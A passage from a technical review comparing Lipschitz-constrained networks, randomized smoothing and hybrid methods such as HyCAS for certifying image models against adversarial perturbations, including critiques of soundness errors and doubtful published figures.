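Massena and colleagues also compared a Lipschitz network with a smoothed network without a Lipschitz constraint. The table shows their results for street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

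| ℓ2 radius | Method | Forward passes | Correct and certified pixels (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

With an unconstrained network, smoothing needed only 80 passes to match the Lipschitz network at radius 0.1, and with 120 passes it was 7.5 points ahead at radius 0.17. Smoothing does badly with 60 passes, probably because it tests a million pixels at once. At radius 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the strictest of these tests requires at least 57 votes, all for the same class, and the first few passes are used only to guess the class.

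The difference in running time, about 600 to 1, is partly due to the software. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only three seconds, so most of the minute is spent on something other than running the network. Massena and colleagues mention the statistical test for each pixel as one cause. A faster implementation could therefore narrow the gap considerably, although 120 passes would still take several seconds.

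A fast certificate can still be weak. Massena and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network to find polyps in endoscopy images, where a surgeon needs answers immediately. A forward pass takes about 0.05 seconds, but for perturbations of length 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels.

### The case for each side

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, which need absolute guarantees. They add that a lower rate would require many more samples. This is true only if the user needs the same radius for unanimous votes. Otherwise, with the same number of samples, reducing α, the allowed rate of false certificates, to one in ten million reduces the largest possible radius by less than 6%. At that level, a software error is probably a bigger risk than an unlucky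 sample.

Deterministic certifiers have software errors too. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier method for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, a model appeared to be certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that radius.

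Certified radii can also be too large when a layer's Lipschitz constant is estimated by power iteration, a common method. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so it is too small if the iteration stops early. LipNeXt doesn't use power iteration, but it trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that its constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the pipeline. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 1%, the network's constant could reach 1.37, and the valid radii would be 27% smaller than the reported ones.

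The Lipschitz approach has an advantage in deployment because the certificate applies to the function that the system runs. The system always returns the same answer for a given input and never abstains because of a close vote. Smoothing needs many forward passes even for a prediction without a certificate, and an attacker can exploit the sampling to force abstentions.

The main argument for smoothing is that it works with any architecture. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A user of smoothing can put a denoiser in front of a pretrained transformer and certify it, then switch to a better model when one appears. A Lipschitz network requires training a new model with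 restricted layers, which greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, even on unaltered images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model for radius 1.0 classifies 41% of these correctly, compared with 57% for the smoothed 50-layer network at σ = 0.5.

### Hybrid architectures

A Lipschitz constraint can also support smoothing. Delattre and colleagues, for example, use a Lipschitz bound on the base network to prove a larger radius for the smoothed classifier. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, which puts both the constraint and additional randomness inside the network. HyCAS replaces each convolution with three parallel branches with limited Lipschitz constants, random filters and random masks.

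For each image, HyCAS computes the usual smoothing radius and a second radius equal to a quarter of the gap between the top two scores. The second radius is valid if the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The published algorithm returns the larger radius and its class.

Returning the prediction with the larger radius is not sound, because the two radii belong to different classifiers. Suppose smoothing predicts "cat" with a radius of 0.30 and the score gap gives "dog" with a radius of 0.20, so the algorithm returns "cat" and 0.30. Moving the input by 0.06, which is within that radius, may reduce the first radius to 0.24 and increase the second to 0.26, and the algorithm then returns "dog". Even when both classifiers predict "cat", only the average of the two radii, 0.25, is safe in general. Dhar and colleagues also describe reporting both radii separately, which avoids this problem.

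Lipschitz constants multiply when blocks are stacked, so if ten blocks each have a constant of at most 2, the stack is only guaranteed a constant of at most 1,024. Dhar and colleagues say the stack's constant is also at most 2. An appendix adds a final rescaling that brings the constant back to 2, but for ten blocks this could divide the score gaps by 512.

HyCAS reports higher certified accuracy than every baseline. On ImageNet at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, it lists 41.1% for its own method and 0% for standard smoothing. The 0% is almost certainly a mistake. The values listed for standard smoothing at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7%, which nearly match the 45.8%, 37.2% and 28.6% that Sun and colleagues give for radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Someone seems to have entered them under radii half the correct size. If so, the lead at radius 1.0 is about four points, on a test of 500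 images.

The figures for the deterministic baselines are also doubtful. The table lists LOT, a Lipschitz network from 2022, at up to 38.4% on ImageNet at radius 1.0, far above LipNeXt's 22.4%. HyCAS may still be useful against known attacks, for which Dhar and colleagues report gains on several medical datasets, but its certified results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

### Choosing a method

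The choice depends mainly on the attack, the time available and whether the user can train a new model:

- A Lipschitz network suits a system that must answer within a fraction of a second, such as a vehicle's camera, if small ℓ2 radii are enough and the operator can train the model from scratch.
- Smoothing suits large images, larger ℓ2 radii and existing models that the user can't change. It requires enough computing power for at least a hundred or so forward passes per prediction, and many more per certificate.
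- Bound propagation is the better choice for ℓ∞ attacks on small images, especially at 8 steps out of 255.
- An exact solver makes sense for a very small network when the user needs to know whether an adversarial example exists, and not just whether a method can rule one out.
- For ℓ1 attacks and adversarial patches, the deterministic forms of smoothing remove the sampling error without requiring a Lipschitz network.
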